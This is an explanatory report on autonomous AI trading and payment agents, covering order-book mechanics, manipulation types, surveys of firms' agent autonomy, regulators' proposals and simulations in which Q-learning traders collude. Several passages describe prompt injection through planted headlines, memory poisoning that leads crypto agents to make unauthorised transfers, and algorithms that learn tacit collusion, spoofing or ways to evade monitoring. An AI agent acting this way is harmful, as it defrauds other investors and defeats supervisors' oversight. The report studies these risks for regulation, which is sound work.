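# Oversight of autonomous AI agents in financial markets: permissions, trading halts and the risk of coordinated manipulation

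## How AI agents trade and pay, and how a market can be manipulated

AI agents now buy and sell shares and crypto-assets, and pay for goods and services, with little or no human approval of each action. In his February 2025 speech *Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Barr, then the US Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, warned that agents told to maximise profit "may converge on strategies to maximize returns through coordinated market manipulation", possibly causing asset bubbles and crashes. He also described a separate danger, "herding behavior", in which many traders may make the same move at once when the technology is everywhere. Barr was exploring hypothetical scenarios, not making forecasts. He cited a paper by the economists Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji on the risk of collusion, but no incident from a live market.

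Jonathan Hall sits on the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England body that oversees financial stability. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) asked whether firms that use AI models could endanger that stability. In November 2026, he said that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

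### Orders, liquidity and price impact

Most stock exchanges set prices through an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell one security. The book ranks offers by price, then by time of arrival. If the highest offer to buy a share is $99.99 and the lowest offer to sell is $100.01, the two-cent gap is the spread. A trader who can wait adds an offer to the book, called a limit order, while one who wants to trade immediately sends a market order, which trades against the best offers already there.

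A market is liquid when people can trade quickly without moving the price much. A deep order book has many shares on offer near the current price, and a thin one has few. Much of that supply comes from market makers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's page *Market Maker* describes a firm that stands ready to buy and sell a stock continuously at a public price. It earns the spread, and its main risk is trading with someone who knows more. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) recounts how high-frequency trading firms had taken over most of this business by the late 2000s. It also summarises Albert Kyle's 1985 model of market making, which economists still use. In that model, an informed trader hides among uninformed ones. The market maker cannot tell them apart, so it uses the total flow of orders to set its price, lowering it when selling is heavy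 because that may mean bad news.

The usual shorthand for this effect, price impact, is:

price change = impact coefficient × net order flow

Net order flow is the number of shares traders buy minus the number they sell. Cont, Kukanov and Stoikov (2010), in *The Price Impact of Order Book Events*, tested how price changes relate to a similar measure in 50 US stocks. Over short intervals, price changes rose linearly with the imbalance between supply and demand at the best prices, and the slope was steeper where the order book was thinner. Their measure counts limit orders and cancellations as well as trades, which suggests that an order can move the price without being executed.

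In the simulated market in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), each share of net order flow moves the price of a $100 stock by $0.0004. One agent selling 300 shares alone would lower the price by 12 cents. If twenty agents each sell 300 shares while other traders buy 1,000 in total, net order flow is −5,000 shares and the price falls by $2, to $98. The price change per share rises up to fivefold as volatility grows, and at the top of that range the same orders would lower the price by $10.

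Someone who expects such a fall can profit by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them, buying them back at a lower price and returning them. A short seller who sold 1,000 shares at $100 and bought them back at $98 would make about $2,000, before fees and the effect of their own orders on the price. A trader cannot profit from a fall caused only by their own orders, at least under the simple formula. If selling 5,000 shares drives the price from $100 to $98, buying them back drives it up to $100 again, so the average price is $99 in both directions and the trader makes nothing. A manipulator therefore needs orders from others, which a large number of agents that react in the same way to the same stimulus could supply.

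### Which software makes the decision

A trading agent is software that chooses and places its own orders without a person approving each one. Automated trading is much older than such agents, and much of it still follows fixed rules, such as "sell 1,000 shares a minute until none remain". These rules may cause damage, but an engineer can read them and work out why.

A self-learning trader finds its strategy by trial and error, a method known as reinforcement learning. Its developer writes a reward function, a formula that scores each outcome, and the software keeps adjusting towards higher scores. Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained an arbitrageur, a manipulator and a crowd-follower in the same environment, each defined by its reward function. The developer's code does not contain the strategy itself, so inspecting that code before release is a weaker check than it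 is for a trader with fixed rules.

In a language-model trader, a large language model reads prices, news and messages and makes the trading decisions. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these systems with older quantitative models, which typically produce only a prediction. The newer agents often run a full loop in which they take in market information, store past experience, reason about a decision, execute it and adjust to the outcome. Some designs divide the work among several model roles, with analysts and researchers supplying information to a manager and a trader. Language-model traders are slow by market standards. Wang and Saxena measured 240 seconds per decision for TradingAgents, a published multi-role design, whereas high-frequency firms compete over microseconds. These agents also act on text that anyone can write.

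Payment agents spend or transfer money on behalf of a person or firm, within an authority given in advance. Aldridge notes that they now have technical standards for paying and for proving identity. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's Deputy Governor for Financial Stability, treated agents that pay and agents that trade as parts of one development in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports that she raised customer consent, liability and fraud as payment issues. The two types of agent are hard to separate in crypto-assets, because a payment agent with a wallet can buy a token, which is trading, as easily as it can pay a bill. It can also spread one owner's money over many accounts, so that a single buyer looks like many.

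### Manipulation, collusion and herding

Coordinated manipulation means that several traders act together to create a false or artificial price from which they, or the person behind them, profit. Most of the methods predate AI:

- Spoofing is placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade, so that others see demand or supply that does not exist. JPMorgan agreed in 2020 to pay $920 million over schemes in precious metals and US Treasuries, one of the cases that Fishman (2025), in *Rewiring Trading Markets*, lists.
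- Wash trading is trading with oneself to fake activity, as when one owner's two wallets sell a token back and forth.
- In a pump-and-dump, organisers buy an asset, talk it up and sell to the people they have attracted. Fishman cites a University College London study that traced such schemes in crypto-assets to fewer than 500 people.
- A false-information scheme plants a lie and trades on the reaction. In 2000 a fake press release about the company Emulex wiped out $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes, as Wang and Saxena recount.
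- Marking the close means trading in the last moments of the day to shift the official closing price. The SEC charged one high-frequency firm with doing so in the final two seconds of almost every trading day for six months.

In collusion, traders hold back from competing with each other so that all of them earn more, with or without an agreement. This does not require fake orders or lies. For example, if two market makers both quote $99.95 and $100.05 when competition would have brought them to $99.99 and $100.01, each earns ten cents instead of two by buying at the lower price and selling at the higher one. In herding, many traders make the same trade at once, with no plan and no common gain in mind.

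Manipulation, collusion and herding need different controls. Against manipulation, surveillance and enforcement have to find the deception and the person who profits from it. Collusion between market makers produces no false order for an automatic check to reject and no sudden fall that would lead an exchange to halt trading. A supervisor would have to compare the spread with what competition should produce, or test the algorithms against each other before firms deploy them. Herding has no culprit to punish, so the useful controls are a pause in trading, restraints on the agents themselves, or more variety among them. Zheng reaches a similar view from simulation, where the manipulator and the crowd-follower produced different patterns of market stress, and argues for rules aimed at each behaviour instead of uniform limits on volatility or turnover.

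Real episodes do not always fit the five methods. In January 2021 retail investors coordinated openly on Reddit to buy shares in the retailer GameStop, and one investment firm closed after losing an estimated $4.5 billion. This fits none of the methods because it involved no false statement or sham order. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) examines planted news, which is a harder case for AI agents. When many agents read the same false post and trade the same way, they inflate volume much as wash trading does, although every order is real. A post late in the session can push the closing price just as marking the close does. The agents are herding, and the manipulator is whoever wrote the post. Trading data alone may not distinguish herding from manipulation.

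### Five ways for agents to end up acting together

Agents may learn to coordinate without anyone intending it, which is the route Barr had in mind. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen. A group that pushes the price up first can sell to the trend-followers who arrive later. Fishman writes that AI systems "are learning to manipulate markets autonomously", but this overstates his evidence, which comes from research simulations.

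Agents may coordinate because their owner instructs them to. Someone who runs fifty wallets can tell fifty agents to buy the same token at noon and sell at one o'clock. This is the least novel form of coordination and probably the easiest to judge in law, since a person gave the order. Agents mainly make the scheme easier to run, because it no longer needs fifty accomplices.

AI agents may be victims of false information. An attacker sells a stock short, publishes a fake headline and waits for agents to sell. Wang and Saxena stress that the attacker does not have to break into any system, because agents that have valid credentials and pursue their owners' goals carry out the attack themselves when they trade on the false headline.

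An attacker may also hijack agents, making them carry out the attacker's instructions instead of pursuing their owners' goals. The methods include prompt injection (hiding commands in text that the model will read), tampering with an agent's stored memory and abusing the tools it can call. Wang and Saxena audited the released code of seven academic trading designs and found that two run model-written code on the operator's own machine without isolating it. In those two designs, a planted headline could let an attacker take control of the computer as well as mislead the model. In a third design, StockAgent, every agent's forum posts are added unfiltered to all the other agents' prompts the next day, so one compromised agent can reach the whole group.

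Finally, agents may share a model and its errors. Builders copy a few published designs and rely on the same models and news feeds, so the same misreading can affect thousands of unconnected accounts. Wang and Saxena cite a prediction market measurement in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The Bank of England is experimenting with simulations to learn which features of agent design drive herding, according to extracts from Breeden's speech published by the law firm Burges Salmon.

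Deceiving or hijacking agents is also more profitable when they share a model, because a headline or hidden command that works on one will probably work on the others. An investigator who finds twenty agents selling in the same minute may therefore have to consider several of these explanations at once.

### One order, from owner to regulator

One of the twenty agents in the worked example holds 300 shares for a retail investor, reads a headline and decides to sell. Its order passes through several parties, each with its own control.

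| Where the order is | What happens there | Control at that step |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Gives the agent money and a task | Permission scoping: advance limits on assets, amounts, counterparties, actions and period |
| Agent | Reads the news and decides to sell | A loss limit or stop rule that runs outside the model |
| Broker | Accepts the order and sends it on | A pre-trade limit, which rejects orders that break a size, price, credit or position rule, and a kill switch, which cancels open orders and stops new ones |
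| Wallet (crypto-assets, in place of a broker) | Signs the transaction | A spending cap, which may include an inter-network limit: a ceiling on what one owner's agents move between venues, payment systems or blockchains in a given time |
| Exchange | Matches the order with a buyer | A circuit breaker, which pauses trading after a large price move; for single US stocks this is Limit Up-Limit Down |
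| Regulator | Examines the records afterwards | An audit trail of who ordered what, when and on what basis, and market surveillance to search it for abuse |

"Inter-network limit" is a descriptive label, not an established standard; the other terms are in common use. In 2024 remarks quoted in Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall wanted stop limits inside the algorithm and human oversight with a kill switch outside it. He also said the trading manager is responsible for whatever the algorithm does.

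Each party has different information. Each owner knows their own agent's instructions but nothing about the other nineteen agents. If the twenty investors use twenty brokers, each broker receives an ordinary order for 300 shares, which moves the price by 12 cents, and has no reason to reject it. The exchange can see all twenty orders and the $2 fall in price, but not the headline or the prompts that produced the orders. A regulator can in principle combine all this information, but only after the trades are done.

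Crypto-assets can shorten this chain. Many blockchain venues replace the order book and the dealer with an automated market maker, a formula that sets the price from the assets in a shared pool. An agent with its own wallet can trade there without a broker, and often no operator can pause the market. The owner's limits on the agent and its wallet may then be the only controls that apply before the trade is final.

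## What firms, surveys and supervisors report about agents in live markets

The clearest evidence of AI agents trading without a person approving each order comes from retail investors. Banks and fund managers use agents widely, mostly for office work and coding, but few let them execute trades. No public case has established that autonomous agents manipulated a market together. Regulators and traders disagree about how reassuring this is, and such manipulation could easily go undetected in the available data.

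### Retail investors' agents

On 27 May 2026 the US brokerage app Robinhood announced that customers would be able to let AI agents trade shares and make purchases on their credit cards. The main safeguard, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026), is that the customer opens a separate trading account and the agent can access only the money in it. Customers connect their own agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI systems use outside data and services. According to The Information, an agent can analyse everything the customer holds at Robinhood, and no person approves each transaction.

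Customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, The Information reported, and more than 150,000 by September, according to Wang and Saxena. Both figures come from Robinhood, which benefits if the product looks popular. The September figure equals about 0.5% of Robinhood's 27.7 million customers, and the share of customers with an account is lower if some opened several.

Neither count shows how much money the accounts hold or how often the agents trade. At an illustrative average balance of $2,000, 150,000 accounts would hold $300 million. That sum would hardly affect the share prices of the largest companies, but a small fraction of it could move a thinly traded stock if many agents bought at once. Wang and Saxena make a similar point about an attacker who compromises some of the agents and uses them to trade in low-liquidity stocks. Robinhood's cap limits how much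 each customer puts at risk but doesn't stop thousands of accounts from making the same trade.

Wang and Saxena name RockAlpha, Composer and Nof1.ai as other services that let AI manage real money. Nof1.ai has run public contests in which language models trade with real funds. Such contests can show whether a model makes or loses money, but a few agents trading small sums reveal little about how thousands would affect prices. Agents that trade from their own crypto wallets are even harder to count, because a wallet address does not show whether a person, a fixed script or an AI model decided on the transaction.

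### What the surveys of finance firms measured

Regulated firms have given their agents much less freedom. In October, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK financial markets, published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded, and 105 of them answered the detailed questions about agents. The percentages below refer to those 105 firms, which could report more than one level of autonomy. The trading examples are illustrations.

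| What the agents may do | What this could mean on a trading desk | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support a decision that a person makes | Suggest selling a share | 80% |
| Act within predefined rules | Sell up to 1,000 shares a day from an approved list | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | Make small sales alone and ask a person about large ones | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | Decide what to sell, when and how much | 2% |

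Most of these agents do not trade. The most common types helped with office productivity and coding. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within the next year, for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, also reports that use in autonomous trading remains limited.

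With 105 respondents, 2% is about two firms and 9% about nine. The firms reported on themselves, and the two regulators presented the results as evidence about the participants, not as a comprehensive assessment. The percentages are also a poor guide to shares of trading, because a large market maker counts the same as a small insurer even though its orders affect prices far more.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times article that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Trading under such a rule can still be automated. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, found in 2023 that machine learning was already widespread in algorithmic trading. Its April 2026 report, *AI in Capital Markets*, describes self-learning models that forecast prices, choose trading venues and decide how to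 split a large order. The report calls fully autonomous trading by AI agents "not widespread" and says such trading typically remains subject to approvals that people designed.

Because of these descriptions, the surveys can miss self-learning trading algorithms. A firm may truthfully report that it has no autonomous AI agent while such an algorithm sets the timing and price of thousands of its orders. The algorithm may not process or generate text, so the firm may not consider it an agent. Yet much of the concern about collusion involves this kind of software.

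*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) puts worldwide adoption of agentic AI among finance firms at 52%, with 29% running pilots and 23% further along. The survey covered 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions, including regulators and AI vendors, but the 52% refers only to the 203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions. Fintechs reported more use than traditional institutions, 57% against 45%, so their large share of the sample raises the overall figure.

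The Cambridge question covered whether firms were adopting the technology, not whether they let it trade, so a company testing an agent that sorts invoices would count towards the 52%. Four of the five most common uses of AI among these firms were back-office functions, and more than half of the firms spent less than $100,000 a year on AI. The survey is more informative about the risk of shared errors: 76% of the finance firms used models from OpenAI and 57% used models from Google. These figures cover all uses of AI, so they do not show that trading decisions depend on the same models.

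Surveys also differ widely on how much autonomy firms allow. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, in which 62% of financial services firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave the agents autonomy. This implies that about 58% of firms have agents with some autonomy, compared with 2% with broad autonomy in the UK survey. Both figures may be accurate, because an agent that files a document without asking has some autonomy, and the UK figures rise steeply once they include agents that act within set rules. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise caution about claims of AI adoption because the industry has no clear definition.

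Information about controls is less complete. Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or protocols for reporting failures. They give no sample size, and Wolters Kluwer sells compliance software to banks, so it benefits commercially if banks appear unprepared. The 72% could also include banks that can switch off their models but have no reporting protocol. Most importantly, the finding concerns banks' AI models in general, so it does not show that 72% of banks, or of brokers, would be unable to cancel a trading agent's orders.

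The UK survey gives firmer evidence of a gap between policy and practice. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed it had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews of their systems. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of the AI systems they buy from third parties, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own safety assurances. If a supplier's update made an agent more likely to sell on bad news, many of the supplier's customers might not find out until they saw the agent's trades.

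### How soon to act

Traders and the Bank of England largely agree that AI agents still have a limited role in financial markets, but there is a dispute about how early to prepare. The traders St. Clair (2026) interviewed for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* think agentic traders are still a distant prospect. They expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee also considers the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited.

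Regulators have good reasons to wait before writing new rules. A firm that lets an agent trade bears the losses if it goes wrong, so it already has a reason to move slowly. Agents in conventional markets also have to go through brokers and trading venues, which control access. And until people agree on what an agent is, detailed rules may cover the wrong software. In the FCA's *The Mills Review*, Mills accepts that greater autonomy shifts risk from single firms towards the whole system, and he wants faster work on the foundations for safe adoption, but he sees no need for the FCA to "rush to write rules".

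The traders' forecast is a weaker guide to retail markets, because an agent that sells shares through an app does not need the relationships that matter when two institutions negotiate a large trade. The traders also have a personal stake in what they forecast.

Those who want earlier action point to the speed of change and to what happens when agents interact. Robinhood's agent accounts roughly doubled between early July and September. The UK regulators' recent survey figures are for 2022, 2024 and 2026, so a product could launch and become widely used between two surveys. Agents can also herd without broad autonomy. An agent allowed to sell only 300 shares a day can still sell them in the same minute as every other agent, and 46% of the UK firms surveyed already have agents that act within rules of this kind, though mostly for work other than trading.

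The Financial Policy Committee also warned that widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond when money runs short. According to Business Quarter, this could happen even if every system worked as its owner intended. Constantin (2026), in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, describes the same concern about agents that react in unison. FStech reports that Breeden also doubts it is realistic for humans to approve every action. If she is right, firms will gradually give up human approval, the safeguard most of them now depend on.

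The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, adds that agents have become more sophisticated since July. It says recent incidents illustrated how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. The report's summary links these developments to cyber and operational risks, and does not present them as market abuse. The committee wants safeguards to increase as firms give their agents more authority, and it considers it unresolved who should compensate customers when an agent's transaction goes wrong.

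In a 2024 speech, Hall warned that "deep trading agents" might collude in ways that escape detection. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. His warning about trading agents, which Jakubowski reported in November 2026, is consistent with that testimony because it concerned a possible danger and not current conditions. Since he had already warned about such agents in 2024, the November warning is weak evidence that anything has gone wrong since he testified.

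In June 2026, within weeks of Robinhood's announcement, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee wrote to Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Their letter contained 13 questions about "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior" by AI agents at registered brokerages, according to Wang and Saxena. Such questions can prompt a regulator to collect data it lacks, but they are not evidence of harm.

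The AFM makes the most specific proposals. It wants authorities to define clear accountability standards before firms deploy trading agents at scale. It proposes that every agent that can place or cancel orders should have a person or company on record as its sponsor, and that an agent created by another agent should inherit that agent's regulatory status. It also suggests stress-testing models for synchronised behaviour, and asks whether authorities need further powers to act when interacting models disrupt a market.

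The AFM presents some of its concerns as hypothetical. One is that agents might trade directly with each other through unauthorised channels, outside the brokers and exchanges that now control access. If such a channel brought together many parties' buying and selling interests, European law might class it as a trading venue that needs a licence. The AFM has not reported that any such channel exists for securities. The case for early action is stronger for testing and record-keeping, which would supply missing evidence, than for trading restrictions based on harms nobody has yet observed.

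### Why a live case would be hard to find

The closest example from a live market began in April 2025, when an X account with just over 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 swung from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain, then lost that gain before the White House denied the rumour. The AFM presents this as a feedback loop in which trading models took in an unverified claim and reacted together.

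The AFM does not identify the models or estimate how much of the swing they caused. People who saw the rumour and older algorithms that trade on headlines may also have contributed. The AFM also does not mention any trade by the person behind the account, which would be needed to show manipulation for profit. Although the episode strongly suggests that one false post can move a very large market, it is poor evidence about AI agents in particular.

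Similar posts could reach agents less directly. The AFM refers to an analysis of 680 million citations in AI systems' answers, which found that the systems often cited unverified, user-written sites such as Reddit. It also mentions Moltbook, a social platform where large numbers of AI agents produce and amplify content. If trading systems draw on these sites, a lie planted there could affect their trades.

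The best evidence on hijacked agents comes from research. The AFM describes academic work on crypto-trading agents that store past messages and records as long-term memory. The researchers showed that an attacker could plant malicious instructions in that memory, which could lead an agent to make unauthorized token transfers. Planted memories persist, so they can affect decisions long after the attack. The work demonstrates a vulnerability but does not document losses in live trading.

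The lack of an established case of coordinated manipulation is weak reassurance, because regulators may not know which orders came from agents. Business Quarter reports that financial institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Robinhood can identify agents that use the accounts it dedicates to them, but if a customer gives an agent the password to an ordinary account, the broker may see only the customer's name. Some institutions have restricted third parties' automated access to customer accounts. These restrictions may reduce the problem, or they may just encourage customers to hide their agents.

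An investigator who knows that an agent placed an order may still struggle to find out why. A self-learning model can combine market prices, news and data from several suppliers, and its behaviour can drift as the data change, even if nobody changes the code. The AFM warns that each part added to such a system can make the audit trail less complete. If the data were poisoned, the investigator must also work out what false information the model received. Some algorithms randomise their timing, spread orders across venues or adapt to monitoring, which can make patterns in their trading harder to detect.

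Collusion is hard to detect because there may be no messages to find. The AFM explains how an algorithm can learn that cutting its price only leads competitors to cut theirs, and so stop doing it. If competing algorithms learn this too, prices stay above the competitive level without any agreement. A supervisor would see wide spreads, but market makers also quote wide spreads when they are worried about risk. Algorithms can also learn spoofing by trial and error. An algorithm with an order to sell may find that placing buy orders first attracts other buyers and raises the price it gets. Cancelling the buy orders afterwards would look suspicious, but honest market makers often cancel orders too.

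Surveillance that focuses on orders may also miss attacks on the information that agents read. The AFM wants European surveillance to cover such attacks, and suggests that the ban on market abuse through "any other behaviour" may need to be reinterpreted to include poisoned data. Regulators' own use of AI is at an early stage. Of the 130 central banks and other authorities in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 31% were piloting or using AI to monitor markets and detect misconduct.

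The AFM proposes that firms document each version of a self-learning model, its retraining history, any change to its objective and any human intervention. An investigator could then check whether two competing market makers began to quote wider spreads after a particular round of retraining, even if the firms had never communicated. Trading data alone would show the wider spreads but not what had changed in the models.

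## Simulations in which self-learning traders collude and move prices together

Researchers cannot tell from trading data whether self-learning traders collude, because they do not know which orders come from which algorithms. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein gives this as a reason for building artificial markets where algorithms trade. In his experiments with Winston Wei Dou and Yan Ji, algorithmic traders that never communicated learned to hold back from competing with each other. A later version that could plan ahead learned to inflate a price and sell to trend-followers. Both results depend on conditions that real markets may not meet.

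### How a Q-learning trader learns

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each trader keeps a table with a row for every situation it can face (a state) and a column for every order it can place (an action). A state combines the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. With 31 possible prices and 10 possible values for each asset, the table has 3,100 rows, and with 15 order sizes it has 46,500 cells.

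Each cell holds a Q-value, which estimates the total future profit from placing that order in that state and choosing the best orders afterwards. In each period the trader either picks the order with the highest Q-value in its row or tries one at random. It then observes its profit and the next state, and revises the one cell it used:

new Q(s,a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s,a) + α × [profit + γ × max Q(next state)]

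Here s is the state, a is the order, and max Q(next state) is the highest Q-value in the next state's row. The learning rate, α, sets how much weight the latest experience gets. The discount factor, γ, sets how much future profit counts compared with profit now. The study's main settings are α = 0.01 and γ = 0.95.

Suppose the cell for buying 300 shares holds $30,000. The trader buys 300 shares, earns $1,800 and reaches a state whose best Q-value is $32,000. The latest experience is worth $1,800 + 0.95 × $32,000 = $32,200, so the new Q-value is 0.99 × $30,000 + 0.01 × $32,200 = $30,022. One trade changes the estimate by only $22, but thousands of similar trades change it a lot. Because the update includes the value of the next state, the trader can also learn to accept a smaller profit now if that leads to a more profitable state.

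Traders place random orders often at first and less often later. In the main experiments, the probability of a random order falls by half after the trader has seen a given asset value about 1.4 million times, which takes roughly 14 million periods. A run ends when no trader's preferred orders have changed for a million periods. The table contains nothing about the other traders, so the algorithm can learn about them only through prices and profits.

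### Competing and holding back

The simulated market extends Kyle's model, in which an informed trader hides among uninformed ones. Every period brings a new asset, such as an option about to expire, which pays its true value at the end of the period. Four kinds of participant trade it:

- Informed speculators know the asset's value exactly. There are two in the main experiments, and Q-learning algorithms play both.
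- Noise traders place random orders, for example because they need cash.
- Information-insensitive investors buy when the price is below the asset's long-run average and sell when it is above. They could be pension funds hedging a risk or retail investors who trade on price charts.
- A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders and sets one price, balancing the cost of holding inventory against the risk of mispricing the asset.

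The study's formulas show why the speculators would gain from holding back. Take an asset that is worth $100 on average but $112 this period, and let each share of net buying raise the price by one cent. Without noise, the outcomes are:

| Shares bought by A and B | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 each (competition) | $108 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 300 each (cartel) | $106 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
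| 400 by A, 300 by B | $107 | $2,000 | $1,500 |

Both earn more if both hold back, but each could gain $200 by no longer holding back while the other still does. Economists have generally assumed that people need to communicate to resist this temptation. Dou and colleagues used the algorithms' profits to measure how far they resisted it, with the competitive profit scored as 0 and the cartel profit as 1. In the example, a profit of $1,750 each would score 0.75.

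That was also the average score across 1,000 runs with very little noise. It corresponds to profits about 10% above the competitive level, compared with 12.5% for a perfect cartel of two. Each algorithm earned about 54 per period in the model's units, and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108. With much more noise, each algorithm again earned about 54, but noise traders lost 20 and the information-insensitive investors lost 88. The market maker roughly broke even in both cases.

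Other investors also get a less accurate price. In the example, the price is $6 below the asset's value under the cartel and $4 below it under competition. Dou and colleagues measure price informativeness as the variance of the speculators' orders divided by the variance of the noise traders' orders. A two-trader cartel places orders three-quarters as large as two competing traders would, which would cut this measure by about 44% if the price response stayed the same. Across the simulations, prices tended to be less informative, pricing errors larger and liquidity lower when collusion was stronger.

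### Little noise: a price that triggers punishment

When there is little noise, traders can tell from the last price whether everyone held back. In the example, a trader who expects $106 and sees $107 can infer that someone bought more. The algorithms learn to place small orders after a moderate price and large ones after a price that has moved too far. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, because a price beyond some threshold triggers a period of aggressive trading that lowers everyone's profits.

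Suppose trader A buys 400 shares and gains $200, and both traders then compete for one period before returning to 300 shares. A loses $200 in that period, worth $190 at a discount factor of 0.95, so A still comes out $10 ahead. If the punishment lasts two periods, it costs A about $370, and A does better by staying at 300 shares. In the simulations, the aggressive trading also lasted about two periods, though it was much weaker in the second.

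The algorithms learn this by trial and error, not by reasoning. Early on, when everyone trades at random, large orders are profitable and earn high Q-values. Once both algorithms use large orders most of the time, profits fall and so do those Q-values. Through occasional random orders, the algorithms then learn that small orders do better after a moderate price. When both place small orders, the next price is also moderate, which leads to more small orders and strengthens the pattern. When the price has moved too far, large orders remain the best response.

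Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by interfering with traders that had finished learning. They forced one to trade more aggressively for a single period. It earned more and its rival lost. In the next period, both traded aggressively and did worse than usual. They also added unexpected noise orders of different sizes. An order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual trade produced no reaction on average, while orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all produced similar punishment, which is consistent with a threshold.

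The most convincing test removed the last price from the algorithms' state. Without it, they could not detect when a trader stopped colluding, and the collusion score fell to zero.

### Much noise: mistakes that happen to help everyone

When noise is high, an algorithm can infer little from the last price about what the other speculator did. The algorithms still earn more than competing traders would, but this is because of a flaw in how they learn.

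In the $112 example, suppose both speculators buy 400 shares and noise traders happen to buy 1,000. The price rises to $118 and each speculator loses $2,400. If each had bought 300 shares, the price would have been $116 and the loss $1,200. After a few such losses, the Q-value of buying 400 shares drops and the algorithm stops placing that order, so it rarely gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. A lucky profit raises the Q-value too far, but the algorithm then keeps placing the order and soon corrects the estimate. Noise affects the profit on large orders more, so the algorithm is more likely to drop them by mistake. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, or "artificial stupidity".

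If only one trader made this mistake, its rival would benefit. When both make it, each gains from the other's caution. The two mechanisms respond differently when conditions change:

| Change | Price-trigger collusion | Over-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers make one trader break ranks | Both trade aggressively in the next period | The other trader does not react |
| Noise increases | Collusion weakens | Collusion strengthens |
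| Traders give future profits more weight | Collusion strengthens | Little effect |
| More informed traders take part | Collusion weakens, from four traders upwards | Collusion weakens |

Collusion is weakest at intermediate levels of noise. Prices in this range are too noisy to reveal when a trader stops colluding, but losses are not yet large enough to deter traders from placing aggressive orders. Goldstein's summary says that collusion does not arise in this range, but the paper itself reports that average profits follow a U-shaped curve and stay above the competitive level throughout.

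The study's settings imply that price-trigger collusion needs a market with exceptionally little noise trading. It dominates only while typical noise orders are smaller than about 2% of one speculator's typical order, and over-pruning becomes dominant at around 15%. Price triggers also fail at any noise level when there are few information-insensitive investors. The market maker then focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders, so the speculators must trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know. Their orders show up too faintly in the price for anyone to monitor. Over-pruning still occurs in these markets, so it may be more relevant in practice.

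Whether over-pruning counts as collusion is disputed. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, counts 322 uses of "collusion" and its variants in the paper by Dou and colleagues, and asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour, as traders earning more than they would under competition when any of them could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. The researchers acknowledge that earlier work on pricing algorithms might not count profits from a learning error as collusion.

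Other investors lose in either case, so Brown's objection is mainly to the word "collusion". But the choice of remedy depends on the cause. Limiting an algorithm's memory may prevent price-trigger collusion, but Dou and colleagues warn that it can make over-pruning worse.

### Algorithms that plan ahead

The collusion study supports only part of Barr's warning about bubbles and crashes. Its traders make prices move too little, and the paper leaves bubbles to future research. The three economists examined bubbles in a second study, which Dou (2026) summarises in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*.

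The algorithms in the first study only react to past outcomes, while those in the second have a planning module that helps them predict how a trade will affect later prices and profits. The second study's simulated market includes trend-followers (positive-feedback investors) and arbitrageurs, who can do only a limited amount of trading against wrong prices.

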